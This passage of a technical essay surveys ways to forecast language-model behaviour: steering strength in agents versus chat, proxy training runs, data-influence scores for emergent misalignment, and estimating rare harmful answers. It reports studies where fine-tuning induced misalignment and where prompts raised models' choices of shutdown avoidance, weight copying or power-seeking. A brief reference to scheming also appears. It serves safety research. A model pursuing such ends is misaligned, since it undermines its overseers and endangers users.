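Khan and colleagues found that crowded features need less force to steer, and Duan found that steering them in GPT-2-small disturbs more of the other features. Together, these findings suggest that features which are easy to steer have more side effects, though neither study measured force and side effects on the same features. Khan and colleagues' explanation is consistent with this, since pushing a feature's neighbours could both reduce the force needed and cause more side effects.

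Even if the tendency exists, it is probably weak. If crowding is the only connection between force and side effects, their correlation should be roughly the product of their correlations with crowding. The highest correlations in the two studies are 0.546 and 0.466, which give a product of about 0.25. The estimates are lower for the two models that appear in both studies. On Gemma-2-2B, Duan's crowding measures predicted the number of disturbed features with a correlation of 0.17. Multiplying that by Khan and colleagues' correlations for layers 20 and 22 gives 0.05 to 0.09. On Llama-3.1-8B, a set of geometric measurements that includes crowding reached 0.54. Even if crowding alone had done as well, Khan and colleagues' correlations for that model would give 0.10 to 0.12.

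Duan steered every feature at the same strength, but a developer would use less strength on features that need less. Suppose one feature reaches the target at a strength of 2 and another at 5. If side effects grow in proportion to strength, the first feature has larger side effects only if it causes more than 2.5 times as much disturbance per unit of strength. A developer choosing between them should measure side effects at the strength each one needs, which takes a few more runs on features they have to run anyway.

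### From chat to agents

Developers usually set the steering strength by testing the model in chat, and may then use the vector in an agent, where the prompt also contains tool descriptions, formatting rules and the results of earlier steps. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* compares the two settings by steering six models to refuse requests or to stop refusing them. For each setting, it plots the behaviour against the strength and finds the half-effect strength, where the behaviour is halfway between its lowest and highest levels. The table leaves out two cases in which steering stopped working properly at or below the half-effect strength.

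| Model and aim | Half-effect strength in chat | In an agent | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, more refusal | 4.8 | 5.9 | +21% |
| OLMo-2-7B, less refusal | 17.9 | 12.4 | −31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, more refusal | 33.0 | 20.6 | −37% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, less refusal | 17.0 | 6.2 | −64% |
| Gemma-3-12B, more refusal | 2,320 | 1,434 | −38% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, more refusal | 17.8 | 17.5 | −1% |

The vectors still worked in agents, but three models needed lower steering strengths than in chat. Llama needed a higher one, though this increase is less certain because a stricter rule about which strengths to include widens its interval to include zero. A strength of 17, chosen in chat to make Qwen2.5-7B refuse less, would be nearly three times the half-effect strength in an agent.

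Testing at a single strength can wrongly suggest that agents are far less sensitive to steering than chat models, or far more. For Llama, the effect in an agent was 7% of the effect in chat at one strength and 111% at another. For Qwen2.5-7B steered towards refusal, the agent effect went from ten times the chat effect down to 0.8 times. The ratios vary this much because the curves of effect against strength reach similar levels at high strengths but start to rise at different points.

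The same work tried to forecast the change from measurements taken before steering, and failed. Its predictor had ranked the first four models perfectly, and then all five. Those rankings are weaker evidence than they seem, because an unrelated measurement would rank four models perfectly one time in 24, and researchers often try several measurements. Before testing Gemma-3-12B, the paper registered a prediction that the half-effect strength would rise, and by more than Llama's relative to the size of each model's activations, but it fell by 38%. Billa's measure, which predicts the best steering layer well in chat, did even worse at forecasting this change. On the four models where the comparison was possible, its squared error was more than 300 times that of guessing the average change.

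Without a working forecast, the developer has to test several strengths in the agent itself. The paper requires at least five, with the highest at least four times the lowest. At $500 per pass over an agent benchmark, testing five strengths at one layer costs $2,500, compared with $55,000 for all 110 settings. Choosing that layer by d′ in chat would not raise the cost, but the paper compares chat and agents at the same layer, so the best layer for an agent could be different.

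## Forecasting the effect of training that is too costly to repeat

Many developers could afford to test five steering strengths at $500 each, but nobody pretrains a large model five times to compare five datasets. Epoch AI, a research institute, found that the cost of training frontier models had grown 2.4-fold a year. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the institute's data up to July 2026. The most expensive single run now costs hundreds of millions of dollars in hardware and energy, about ten times as much as in 2023. At $300 million a run, comparing 25 datasets at full size would cost $7.5 billion. By comparison, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in total on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

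Developers run many experiments, but mostly at smaller scales. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that only about a tenth went to the final training runs of models it released. Much of the rest paid for forecasts, such as proxy runs. Developers can also examine the training data before using it, or ask an AI model to predict the effect of training on it.

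### Fitting a curve to small runs

A developer who relies on proxy runs trains several small models, records the loss of each, and extends the trend to the full size. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. It is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a loss of 2.6 corresponds to a typical probability of about 7%. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, use a common form of the curve, known as a scaling law:

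L(C) = A/C^α + E

C is the compute spent on training. E is the floor, the loss that would remain however much compute the developer used. A describes how far above the floor the loss starts, and α describes how fast it falls.

Suppose runs with 1, 100 and 10,000 units of compute end with losses of 4.0, 3.2 and 2.8. The first hundredfold increase in compute reduced the loss by 0.8 and the second by 0.4. If each further hundredfold increase reduces the loss by half as much as the one before, the remaining reductions will total 0.4, so the loss will approach a floor of 2.4. The three runs are 1.6, 0.8 and 0.4 above that floor, so in the formula L = E + A/C^α, where L is loss and C is compute, E is 2.4, A is 1.6 and α is about 0.15. A run with a million units of compute should therefore reach a loss of 2.6.

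Suppose the third run had ended with a loss of 2.82 through bad luck. The same steps would then give a forecast of 2.64 for the large run and a floor of 2.48. An error of 0.02 in one small run thus leads to an error twice as large in the forecast and almost four times as large in the floor.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, saw this happen with real models when they fitted the curve to separate samples of 128 runs on models of 4 to 34 million weights. The fits agreed near the data but had very different floors. Far enough beyond the data, the forecast is almost entirely the floor, so a developer who compares two options there is comparing two poorly estimated numbers.

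They also found that small models give a usable curve only after a lot of tuning of hyperparameters, which are training settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. When they tried four combinations of settings at each size, no curve was visible. With 64 it was visible but imprecise, and only with 256 was it accurate when tested on a model of 268 million weights. One run at a billion weights takes as much compute as 1,024 runs at 34 million or 65,536 runs at 4 million. By the same arithmetic, 256 runs at each of the four sizes they used take about a third of the compute of one billion-weight run.

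Lourie and colleagues tried the method on an old question about where to put a language model's normalisation layers, which keep its activations in a manageable range. Modern models put them before each block, while the original design put them after. When the researchers fitted a separate floor for each design, the original design's curve eventually overtook the modern one's, at sizes beyond those they had tested. When they assumed a common floor, the modern design stayed ahead. They chose the modern design, partly because it did better at sizes near those tested and partly because the original was harder to tune at every size. That is a sensible way to decide, but it uses the curve as only one piece of evidence among several.

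Extrapolation can work over much larger differences in scale. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) cites developers who accurately predicted the performance of a model with 67 billion weights from proxies that used a thousandth of the compute. The same paper points out that proxy runs alone can't establish whether their results carry over to a larger size. Finding out requires at least a few larger runs.

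### From loss to behaviour

Few developers care about loss for its own sake. To forecast a test score, Magnusson and colleagues add a second curve, which converts loss into accuracy:

Acc(L) = a/(1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

For a test with four answer choices, b might be 0.25, the score from guessing, and a might be 0.75. With k = −5 and L₀ = 2.7, the three small runs in the example would score 25%, 31% and 53%, and the large run, with a loss of 2.6, should score 72%. If the forecast loss is 2.64 instead, the forecast accuracy drops to 68%. A chance error of 0.02 in one small run's loss therefore lowers the forecast accuracy by almost four points, even if the second curve is exactly right.

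A model's accuracy on a task often can't be forecast reliably from its loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had supported such forecasts. Performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, accuracy got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, showed no trend, or was too noisy to use. The trend also depended on details of the experiment. On one test of common sense, accuracy went up and down with scale in one research group's models but followed a clean curve in another's. The groups had used several of the same training datasets, but their experiments differed in details such as the number of answer choices.

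Comparing datasets is harder still, because the loss depends on which text the developer measures it on. When Lourie, Hu and Cho measured loss on ordinary web text, models trained on the RedPajama dataset looked better on a test of conversational questions than models trained on C4. When they measured loss on computer code, the C4 models looked better. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues therefore restrict their method to changes in the model, such as the position of a layer. Models trained on the same data tend to have equal abilities when their loss is equal, so a developer can compare their designs by loss alone, but this no longer holds when the training data changes.

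All these tests have right answers. There is no particular reason to expect a behaviour such as sycophancy to follow loss more closely than a reading test does, so a developer should check for the trend in models of several sizes before extrapolating it.

### Predicting which option wins

Choosing between datasets, like choosing between edits to a model's internals, requires a correct ranking but not accurate scores. Magnusson and colleagues measured how often small training runs rank two datasets correctly. They trained models on 25 datasets at 14 sizes, from 4 million to a billion weights, with three random starting points for each, for a total of 1,050 models. This took about 820,000 hours on H100 chips, or roughly $2 million at $2.50 an hour. For every pair of datasets, they checked whether the one that did better at a small size also did better at a billion weights, averaged over ten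 question-answering tests. The dataset that did better at 150 million weights also did better at a billion in about 80% of pairs. A run at 150 million weights takes about 2% of the compute of a billion-weight run, so testing all 25 datasets at that size takes about half the compute of one full run.

Ranking datasets by their results in small models can't anticipate a crossover, where one dataset does better in small models and another in large ones. Scaling laws can in principle, but Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of fitting them, and none picked the better dataset more often than the ranking did for the same compute. Presumably extrapolation errors cancelled out any gain from anticipating crossovers.

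The hit rate varied widely between tests. Models trained with 0.001% of the target run's compute gave useful predictions for ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, but no run much smaller than the target did for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Small models often give poor predictions because they get nearly every hard question wrong, whatever their training data. Magnusson and colleagues therefore measured the probability the model gave to the correct answer, which can rise from 0.1% to 1% while the model still gets every question wrong. Using this measure, runs with 0.01% of the target's compute predicted more than 80% of the winners on five benchmarks, including two coding tests that small models otherwise fail completely. Two mathematics tests remained close to unpredictable.

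Small runs can also favour one dataset because of how the developer trained them. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained a small model on two versions of the same dataset, one with more of the duplicated text removed. The better version changed when they raised the learning rate slightly. Their explanation starts from a single training step with learning rate η, which changes the loss on test text by roughly

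−ηg + ½η²c

where g measures how well the step suits the test text and c measures how sharply the loss curves. Suppose dataset A has g = 1 and c = 8, and dataset B has g = 0.8 and c = 2. At η = 0.01, A lowers the loss by 0.0096 and B by 0.0079, so A wins. At η = 0.1, A lowers it by 0.06 and B by 0.07, so B wins.

They recommend training proxies at a very low learning rate, where the term with c hardly matters. They tested this on 23 datasets and, unlike Magnusson and colleagues, tuned the larger models separately for each dataset, as a company would before an expensive run. The table compares their rank correlations with others. The results for mixtures are from *Olmix* (2026), which used small models to rank different proportions of the same sources.

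| What the small runs ranked | Small models | Large models | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 datasets (Magnusson and colleagues) | 150 million weights | 1 billion | 80% of pairs, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.8 |
| 23 datasets, usual learning rate (Wang and colleagues) | 70 to 125 million | GPT2-Large | below 0.75 |
| 23 datasets, low learning rate (Wang and colleagues) | 70 to 125 million | GPT2-Large | above 0.92 |
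| Mixtures (*Olmix*) | 1 million | 1 billion | 0.73 |
| Mixtures (*Olmix*) | 15 million or more | 1 billion | about 0.89 |

These forecasts are much better than most of those for steering, and good enough to draw up a shortlist. If the true quality of 25 datasets is normally distributed and the correlation is 0.8, the dataset that comes first in the small runs is on average 1.6 standard deviations better than the mean. Running the top three at full size and keeping the best raises that average to 1.8, and running all 25 raises it to 2.0.

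But none of the target models in the table has much more than a billion weights, and the ranking of the options can change over a far smaller difference in size. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) studied how many times to repeat a small dataset during training. In a model of 35 million weights, 36 repetitions gave a lower loss than 24. In a model of 80 million, the loss was 0.139 lower with 24 repetitions than with 36, which means the model gave the correct token about 15% more probability. Wang and colleagues' advice on learning rates doesn't help here, because they tested it only on training that uses each text once.

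### Scoring the training data

Proxy runs compare whole datasets, but a developer may want to know which examples in a dataset will cause trouble, particularly before fine-tuning. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in conversations unrelated to code (recounted in Nadaf, 2026, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*). Fine-tuning on bad medical or financial advice has the same effect, which is known as emergent misalignment.

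Influence functions estimate how much each training example contributes to a behaviour. Training ends near a point where small changes to the weights no longer reduce the average loss. If the developer gives one example z slightly more emphasis, that point moves. How far it moves depends on the slope of the example's own loss, ∇L(z), and on the curvature of the average loss, H. Multiplying the movement by the slope of the behaviour φ gives

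influence of z on φ = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Suppose a model has one weight, the curvature is 4, the example's slope is 2, and the behaviour rises by 3 for each unit increase in the weight. The example's influence is then −3 × 2/4 = −1.5, so putting more emphasis on the example should reduce the behaviour, and removing the example should increase it.

For a model with 7 billion weights, H has about 49 billion billion entries, so researchers use approximations. A more basic limitation is that the formula uses the slopes of a model that has already been through the training. Influence functions therefore forecast the result of a second training run with some examples removed, but only after the developer has paid for the first run.

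Runjin Chen, Arditi and colleagues proposed a method in *Persona Vectors* (2025) that works before any training. A persona vector is a steering vector for a character trait such as evil or sycophancy. For each training question x with the answer y, the developer also collects the model's own answer y′, and calculates

vᵀ[a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

where a stands for the activations and v for the persona vector. Suppose v is (0.6, 0.8), the training answer gives the activations (3, 2), and the model's own answer gives (1, 1). The difference is (2, 1), and its projection onto v is 2.0. A high score means that the example pulls the model towards the trait. If the model would have given much the same answer anyway, the score is close to zero, since there is little for training to change.

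In *Concept Influence* (2026), Kowal, Paulo and colleagues show that this projection is a simplified influence function that targets a trait instead of particular answers and leaves out the curvature. For 1,000 examples, the projection took 142 seconds and the ordinary influence function took 1,161. Also leaving out the model's own answers cut the projection's time to 57 seconds. They tested the methods by removing the highest-scoring examples from four datasets, each half harmless and half harmful, and retraining. The trait weakened in every setting. Their own method, which targets a trait but keeps the curvature, worked best, and the quick projections often did about as well as ordinary influence functions.

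### A harmfulness rating may be enough

Half of the examples in those datasets were harmless, so a method could do well just by separating bad advice from good, which doesn't require influence functions. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) compared influence functions with WildGuard, an existing classifier that rates how harmful a text is. On a mixture of good and bad advice, removing examples by WildGuard's rating changed misalignment as much as removing them by influence.

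They then used 5,900 examples of career advice, all of it bad. The table shows how often a 7-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers after training on the examples that remained.

| Fifth of the examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None, or chosen at random | about 45% |
| Most influential | about 40% |
| Least influential | almost 55% |
| Most harmful, by WildGuard's rating | no significant change |
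| Least harmful, by WildGuard's rating | about 47% |

Influence scores contain information that the harmfulness rating lacks, though a model that gives misaligned answers 40% of the time is not a success. The difference was larger when Paulo and colleagues trained on a small selection. A well-chosen 5% of the bad advice produced a misalignment rate of up to 60%, while a different 5% produced only 20%. WildGuard also identified the more damaging examples in that test, and its ratings don't require a training run.

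Influence scores worked best on the model that had produced them, though scores from other models helped somewhat. This makes it less useful to save compute by calculating the scores on a small model and using them to clean the data for a large one.

### Harmless-looking data

Neither kind of score helps much when the data looks harmless. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on wrong answers to questions about arithmetic, trivia, cooking and sport. As the arithmetic answers became more wrong, misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% to over 60%. The researchers then taught models single false facts using two kinds of data, one from a model told to assert the falsehood and never admit it, and the other from a model given a description of a world in which it was true. The first kind caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts.

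A developer who screened these datasets would have had no warning. Two content filters flagged at most 2.2% of any dataset, although they flagged 76% to 99% of openly harmful advice. Persona vectors detected the falsehood, but both versions scored about the same on every trait, so the developer could not have told from the scores which would do more damage.

How little the original model believed the wrong answers was a better predictor. In each of the four subjects, the less it believed them, the more misaligned it became after training on them, with correlations above 0.8 on one set of test questions and above 0.7 on another. The developer can measure this belief before training by asking multiple-choice questions. The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because each subject had only five levels of wrongness, and anything that rises steadily with wrongness would correlate with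 the result. The measurement is also the same for both ways of teaching one false fact, because the fact and the original model are the same, so it can't be used to tell them apart. How much of the true belief survived training predicted misalignment very well, with a correlation of 0.96 for the instructed versions, but measuring that requires running the training.

High scores can be misleading too. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) identified SAE features that cause misalignment when steered, and searched a million web documents for those that activated them most. They found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably misalign the models, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same material did. The features responded to the subject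 of the text, but its format or wording also affected whether training on it caused misalignment.

### A subspace that exists before the training

Nadaf looked for the causes of emergent misalignment inside the model instead of in the data. Before any harmful fine-tuning, Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct the same answer twice, once after an instruction that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as careful. Since the answers were identical, any difference in activations had to come from the description of the speaker. Nadaf repeated this for many answers in four subjects and kept the four main directions of difference for each subject. The four-dimensional subspaces from different subjects overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would.

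Next, Nadaf removed the subspace from the model's activations at every step of a harmful fine-tune. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0%, while removing a random subspace of the same size had no effect. Adding the subspace to the original model, without any fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

A measurement made before training therefore located the part of the model that the training would use. This is a useful forecast of mechanism, but only running the fine-tune could show that the rate would fall to 0%. Removing the subspace also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, so a developer with a legitimate use for that data might not want the result. These results come from one model.

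Nadaf also tried to forecast the outcome from the first training step. For each of 75 groups of test questions, Nadaf multiplied the direction of that step by the slope of the model's preference for a misaligned answer over an aligned one. These forecasts correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with how far the preference moved over as many as 375 steps.

The first step mostly predicts which questions are easily affected by training, whatever the data, so it would not have reliably helped a developer choose the safer dataset, even though the forecast looks excellent. Across questions, the scores for insecure code and for the same code presented as teaching material had a correlation of 0.99. Insecure code scored slightly higher than the teaching version on average, but ordinary harmless chat scored higher than both. When Nadaf had the fine-tuned models write free answers, 1.8% to 5.2% were misaligned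 after training on insecure code, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the teaching version.

### Asking an AI model

Experienced researchers often guess how an experiment will turn out, and AI models can do the same. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how accurate the models' guesses are. In this benchmark, a person or an AI model proposes machine-learning experiments, and a separate AI agent runs them on a single H100 chip, with 40 hours of chip time for each attempt at a task. Jaffe and Sherburn took 1,173 experiments from 120 of these attempts, covering four tasks. They gave various models a description of each experiment, along with the earlier experiments in the same attempt and their scores, and asked them to predict the new experiment's score.

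Jaffe and Sherburn divided each raw error by the average size of the change between consecutive scores earlier in the attempt, because a raw error would mean different things on different tasks. If the earlier scores were 0.50, 0.54, 0.52 and 0.58, the changes were 0.04, 0.02 and 0.06, which average 0.04. A model that predicts 0.60 when the result is 0.57 is off by 0.03, so its scaled error is 0.75. They capped each scaled error at 2 so that a few wild guesses would not dominate, then averaged the results.

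| Prediction | Average scaled error |
|---|---|
| The same score as last time | 0.608 |
| The best score so far | 0.561 |
| Halfway from the last score to the noise floor | about 0.41 |
| Noise floor | 0.211 |

The noise floor is the error that would remain if a forecaster knew the true average result of every experiment. To estimate it, Jaffe and Sherburn ran 24 experiments nine times each with different random numbers. Their estimate excludes variation in how the coding agent carries out the same description, so the true floor is probably higher.

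The best models have an error of about 0.41, halfway between the error from repeating the last score and the noise floor. Their error is 27% lower than that from predicting the best score so far, which is a fairer comparison because a developer could make that prediction without any AI. If progress continues at the same rate, models will close 90% of the gap between repeating the last score and the noise floor by October 2030.

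An error of 0.41 is small enough for a model to spot an experiment that will fail badly, but not to choose between two that differ by a tenth of a typical change. Claude Opus 5.5 proposed about 24 experiments in each 40-hour attempt, so the average one cost about $4 of chip time. By the break-even rule, a promising idea in these tasks is usually worth running at that price. Predictions would be far more useful before a pretraining run, but the model would then have no earlier results from the same setup to learn from, whereas Jaffe and Sherburn's models had at least two for every prediction.

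### Small fine-tunes

Someone who favours direct runs could accept the case for forecasting pretraining but still object to forecasting emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning a small model for 30 minutes on one chip costs about $1.25. If Kowal and colleagues' timings hold on the same kind of chip, computing influence functions for 6,000 examples takes almost two hours and costs about $5. The forecast would then cost four times as much as the run, and it needs a completed run to start from.

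The objection is right for a single dataset. A developer who wants to know whether a dataset will misalign a small model should fine-tune the model on it and ask the model questions. This would have caught the false facts that the content filters missed, because those facts caused misalignment broad enough to appear in standard tests. Twelve runs with different random seeds, the number Paulo and colleagues used for each comparison, would cost $15.

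The case for retraining is much weaker when the developer wants to know which examples to remove. Testing each of 5,900 examples by leaving it out, with 12 runs each, would cost about $88,000 and almost certainly fail. Removing the most influential fifth of the bad career advice lowered misalignment by five percentage points, an average of about 0.004 points per example. To measure a difference that small, the developer would have to grade more than a hundred million answers. The developer can instead rank the examples by influence score in a couple of hours, then use a few runs to check whether removing the highest-ranked ones helps.

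The objection also fails when the model is large enough to make each fine-tune expensive. A small model is then only a proxy, and its usefulness depends on what the developer wants to know. All the models that Paulo and colleagues trained on the same bad advice became misaligned, so misalignment in a small model is a fair sign that a large one is at risk. The small model is a less reliable guide to how misaligned the large one will become. In Vetter and colleagues' experiments, the same kinds of data produced misalignment rates between 17% and 35%, depending on the model and the subject. Small models are even less reliable for identifying the examples responsible, so a developer who plans to remove some of them should compute the influence scores on the large model, after at least one fine-tune at full size.

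## Estimating behaviour too rare to appear in a test

The models misaligned by bad fine-tuning data gave misaligned answers to from a few per cent to more than half of the test questions, so a few hundred answers were enough to reveal the problem. Other failures matter even if they occur in only one in a million messages. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that rate, there would be more than 2,500 failures a day.

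### What a clean test rules out

If each answer fails independently with probability p, all n answers in a test pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−np). This probability is about 5% when np is 3, so a test without a single failure rules out rates above about 3/n with 95% confidence. To rule out a rate of one in a million, a developer needs about three million answers without a failure.

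*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) mentions a study in which a version of OpenAI's o4-mini, trained not to scheme, showed no misgrading in 2,800 attempts. The model's true misgrading rate could still be as high as one in 930.

It takes even more answers to show that an intervention has made a rare failure rarer. If the rate is p₁ before the intervention and p₂ after it, the number of answers needed from each version of the model is about

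(1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁ + p₂)/(p₁ − p₂)²

where 1.96 is for a two-sided test at the 5% level and 0.84 is for an 80% chance of detecting the change. For an intervention that halves a rate of one in 100,000, this comes to 4.7 million answers from each version, with about 47 failures before and 24 after. At 2.5 billion messages a day, the same intervention would prevent 12,500 failures daily.

At the token prices used earlier, grading both sets of answers would cost about $71,000 with Claude Opus 4.6 or $4,000 with MiniMax M2.7. The grader would also have to be extremely accurate. If it wrongly flagged one good answer in 10,000, it would flag about 470 good answers in each set, 10 to 20 times the number of real failures, and someone would have to check every flagged answer.

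### Rare requests and rare answers

A failure can be rare because few requests provoke it or because any one request provokes it only occasionally. Chat models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so the same request can get thousands of different answers.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 313 harmful requests, with no attempt to trick them into complying. When the models always chose the most likely token, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully and Olmo-3-7B answered 0.3%. Over 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests and Olmo to 17.9%. Some of these apparently harmful answers may be grading errors, because a grader that wrongly flags one answer in 10,000 has a 63% chance of flagging at least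 one of 10,000 harmless answers.

Angell and colleagues also found that innocuous rewordings of a request can change its failure rate by several orders of magnitude. A precise rate for one wording therefore doesn't reliably predict the failure rate once the model is in use, so a developer also has to know how rates vary between requests.

### Extrapolating from the worst requests

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predict how a model will behave on many more requests than anyone has tested. They first measure each test request's elicitation probability, the chance that a random answer to it shows the behaviour. A developer can estimate this by sampling many answers or, if the behaviour is producing one particular sentence, calculate it from the model's token probabilities in a single pass. This probability will be higher for some requests than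 others even if no answer in an ordinary test would have shown the behaviour.

Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

which rises with p. The statistical theory of extreme values suggests that among the highest scores, the share of requests above a given score follows a straight line on a log scale:

ln(share of requests above ψ) = aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line.

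For example, a test of 1,000 requests might have a tenth-highest elicitation probability of 0.01% and a highest of 1%. The values of −ln p are 9.2 and 4.6, so the scores, −ln(−ln p), are −2.22 and −1.53. The score therefore rises by 0.69 between the worst request in 100 and the worst in 1,000. A line through these two points (the real method uses all ten) adds another 0.69 for each further tenfold increase in requests, which is equivalent to taking the square root of p each time.

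| Number of requests | Elicitation probability of the worst one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 1% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 10% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 32% (forecast) |

The forecast depends heavily on a few requests. If the highest probability in the test had been 2%, the forecast for 100,000 requests would be 49%.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 requests for each of 19 pieces of harmful chemical or biological information. They used 100 to 1,000 of these to forecast results for much larger sets. They then compared the straight line's forecasts with those from a bell curve fitted to all the scores. The table gives typical errors as multiples, converted from the paper's average errors on a log scale.

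| Quantity forecast | Straight line | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 47-fold | 230-fold |
| Share of requests above a set probability | 6-fold | 4,500-fold |
| Chance of at least one failure | 19-fold | 330-fold |

Because most of the probabilities were tiny, the 47-fold error corresponded to an average error of less than two percentage points in the highest elicitation probability. The forecast was within a factor of ten in 72% of cases. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve, which matters because a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance. In a smaller but more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

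They also tried 100,000 system prompts, the instructions a developer uses to set up a model as, say, a health assistant. The model answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown, and copying its weights elsewhere. When no tested prompt had made the misaligned choice more likely than not, the forecast of the highest probability was off by 0.14 on average. Writing a system prompt is an intervention, so this method uses at most 1,000 direct runs to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 possible interventions, though it doesn't identify which prompt would produce that result.

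The method assumes that test requests and real ones come from the same population, which may not be true. Jones and colleagues also tested it only up to a thousandfold increase in the number of requests, but ChatGPT receives 2.5 million times as many messages in a day as there are in a test of 1,000 requests.

Forecasts this rough are of limited use for choosing between two options. In another experiment, Jones and colleagues used them to predict which of two models would find more effective harmful requests for the same money. They were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the model that won more often. When the two models' results differed by more than a factor of 100, they were right 79% of the time.

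### Making failures common and correcting for it

When the failure is a rare answer to a known request, a developer can sample from an altered model that fails more often and then correct for the alteration. This is called importance sampling. Let p(x) be the probability that the original model gives answer x, and q(x) the probability that the altered model does. After sampling n answers from the altered model, the estimate is

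(1/n) × the sum of p(x)/q(x) over the answers that fail

Suppose a model can fail in two ways, by giving answer A or answer B. The original model gives A with probability 0.00001 and B with probability 0.000001, while the altered model gives A with probability 0.2 and B with probability 0.1. Each answer is weighted by its original probability divided by its altered probability, so each A counts for 0.00005 and each B for 0.00001. A sample of 1,000 answers from the altered model should contain about 200 As and 100 Bs, whose weights add up to 0.011. Dividing by 1,000 gives 0.000011, the original model's correct failure rate. Sampling from the original model would take about 90,000 answers to find one failure.

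The estimate is right on average for any altered model that can produce every failure, but a badly chosen altered model makes it useless in practice. Suppose the original model gives a third failure, C, with probability 0.00004, and the altered model gives it with probability only 0.000001. Then 999 samples out of 1,000 will contain no C, and each will give an estimate of about a fifth of the true rate. In the remaining sample, a single C counts for 40 and raises the estimate to 4%.

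In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) found importance sampling more accurate than the other methods they tested on language models of one to four layers. They altered the distribution of inputs instead of the model, and defined failure as the model choosing one particular token as the most likely next one. They gave each method 65,536 runs of the model, and used 4.3 billion runs to establish the true rates, which were between one in a billion and one in 100,000.

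Their other approach, activation extrapolation, was less accurate but still better than ordinary sampling. Its best version splits each final activation into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part. If the parts are independent, 65,536 real activations give 4.3 billion artificial ones, some of which may produce the rare token even if no real one did. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a later method that searches activations, rather than texts, for the rare event.

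Importance sampling has since given better results on larger models. Angell and colleagues created the altered model with a steering vector that makes harmful answers more likely, and chose the vector's strength by trying several settings on a tenth of the requests. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and they could estimate rates of about one in 10,000 from 500 answers. The method also worked for sycophancy and hallucination.

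Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, train the altered model instead, changing the original model's weights to make the failure more common and penalising changes that make the correction factors unstable. For events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, this was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, including the training. The estimates are still rough. For GPT-2 Small, 95% of the estimates for a typical event rarer than one in ten million were within a factor of about 16 of the truth. Yang and colleagues also chose events whose true rates they could check, such as the appearance of certain tokens, which a program can recognise far more easily than deception.

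### Spending samples on promising beginnings

Liu and colleagues adapted weighted ensemble sampling from simulations of molecules. Without altering the model, the method stops answers partway through and gives more of the remaining samples to those that look likely to fail.

Suppose the model has started eight answers, each with a weight of 1/8. After a few tokens, one looks likely to fail and seven look harmless. A program makes four copies of the suspicious answer, each with a weight of 1/32. It then draws four times at random from the other seven and gives each draw a weight of 7/32. The model continues all eight, and the program regroups them at the next checkpoint. The estimated failure rate is the total weight of the answers that end in failure. If two of the suspicious copies fail and nothing else does, the estimate is 2/32, or 6.25%.

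The program keeps each group's total weight the same when it copies or drops answers, so the estimate is right on average whatever signal it uses to group them, and a poor signal only wastes samples. Liu and colleagues tested several signals on a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, using an opening that led to a toxic story about once in 80,000 attempts. Each run used 14,336 samples. The table gives the typical error of one run and the efficiency compared with ordinary sampling.

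| Signal used for grouping | Typical error | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Activations averaged over all tokens, then toxicity score | 0.0000200 | 2.16 |
| Last token's activations at two layers, then toxicity score | 0.0000207 | 2.02 |
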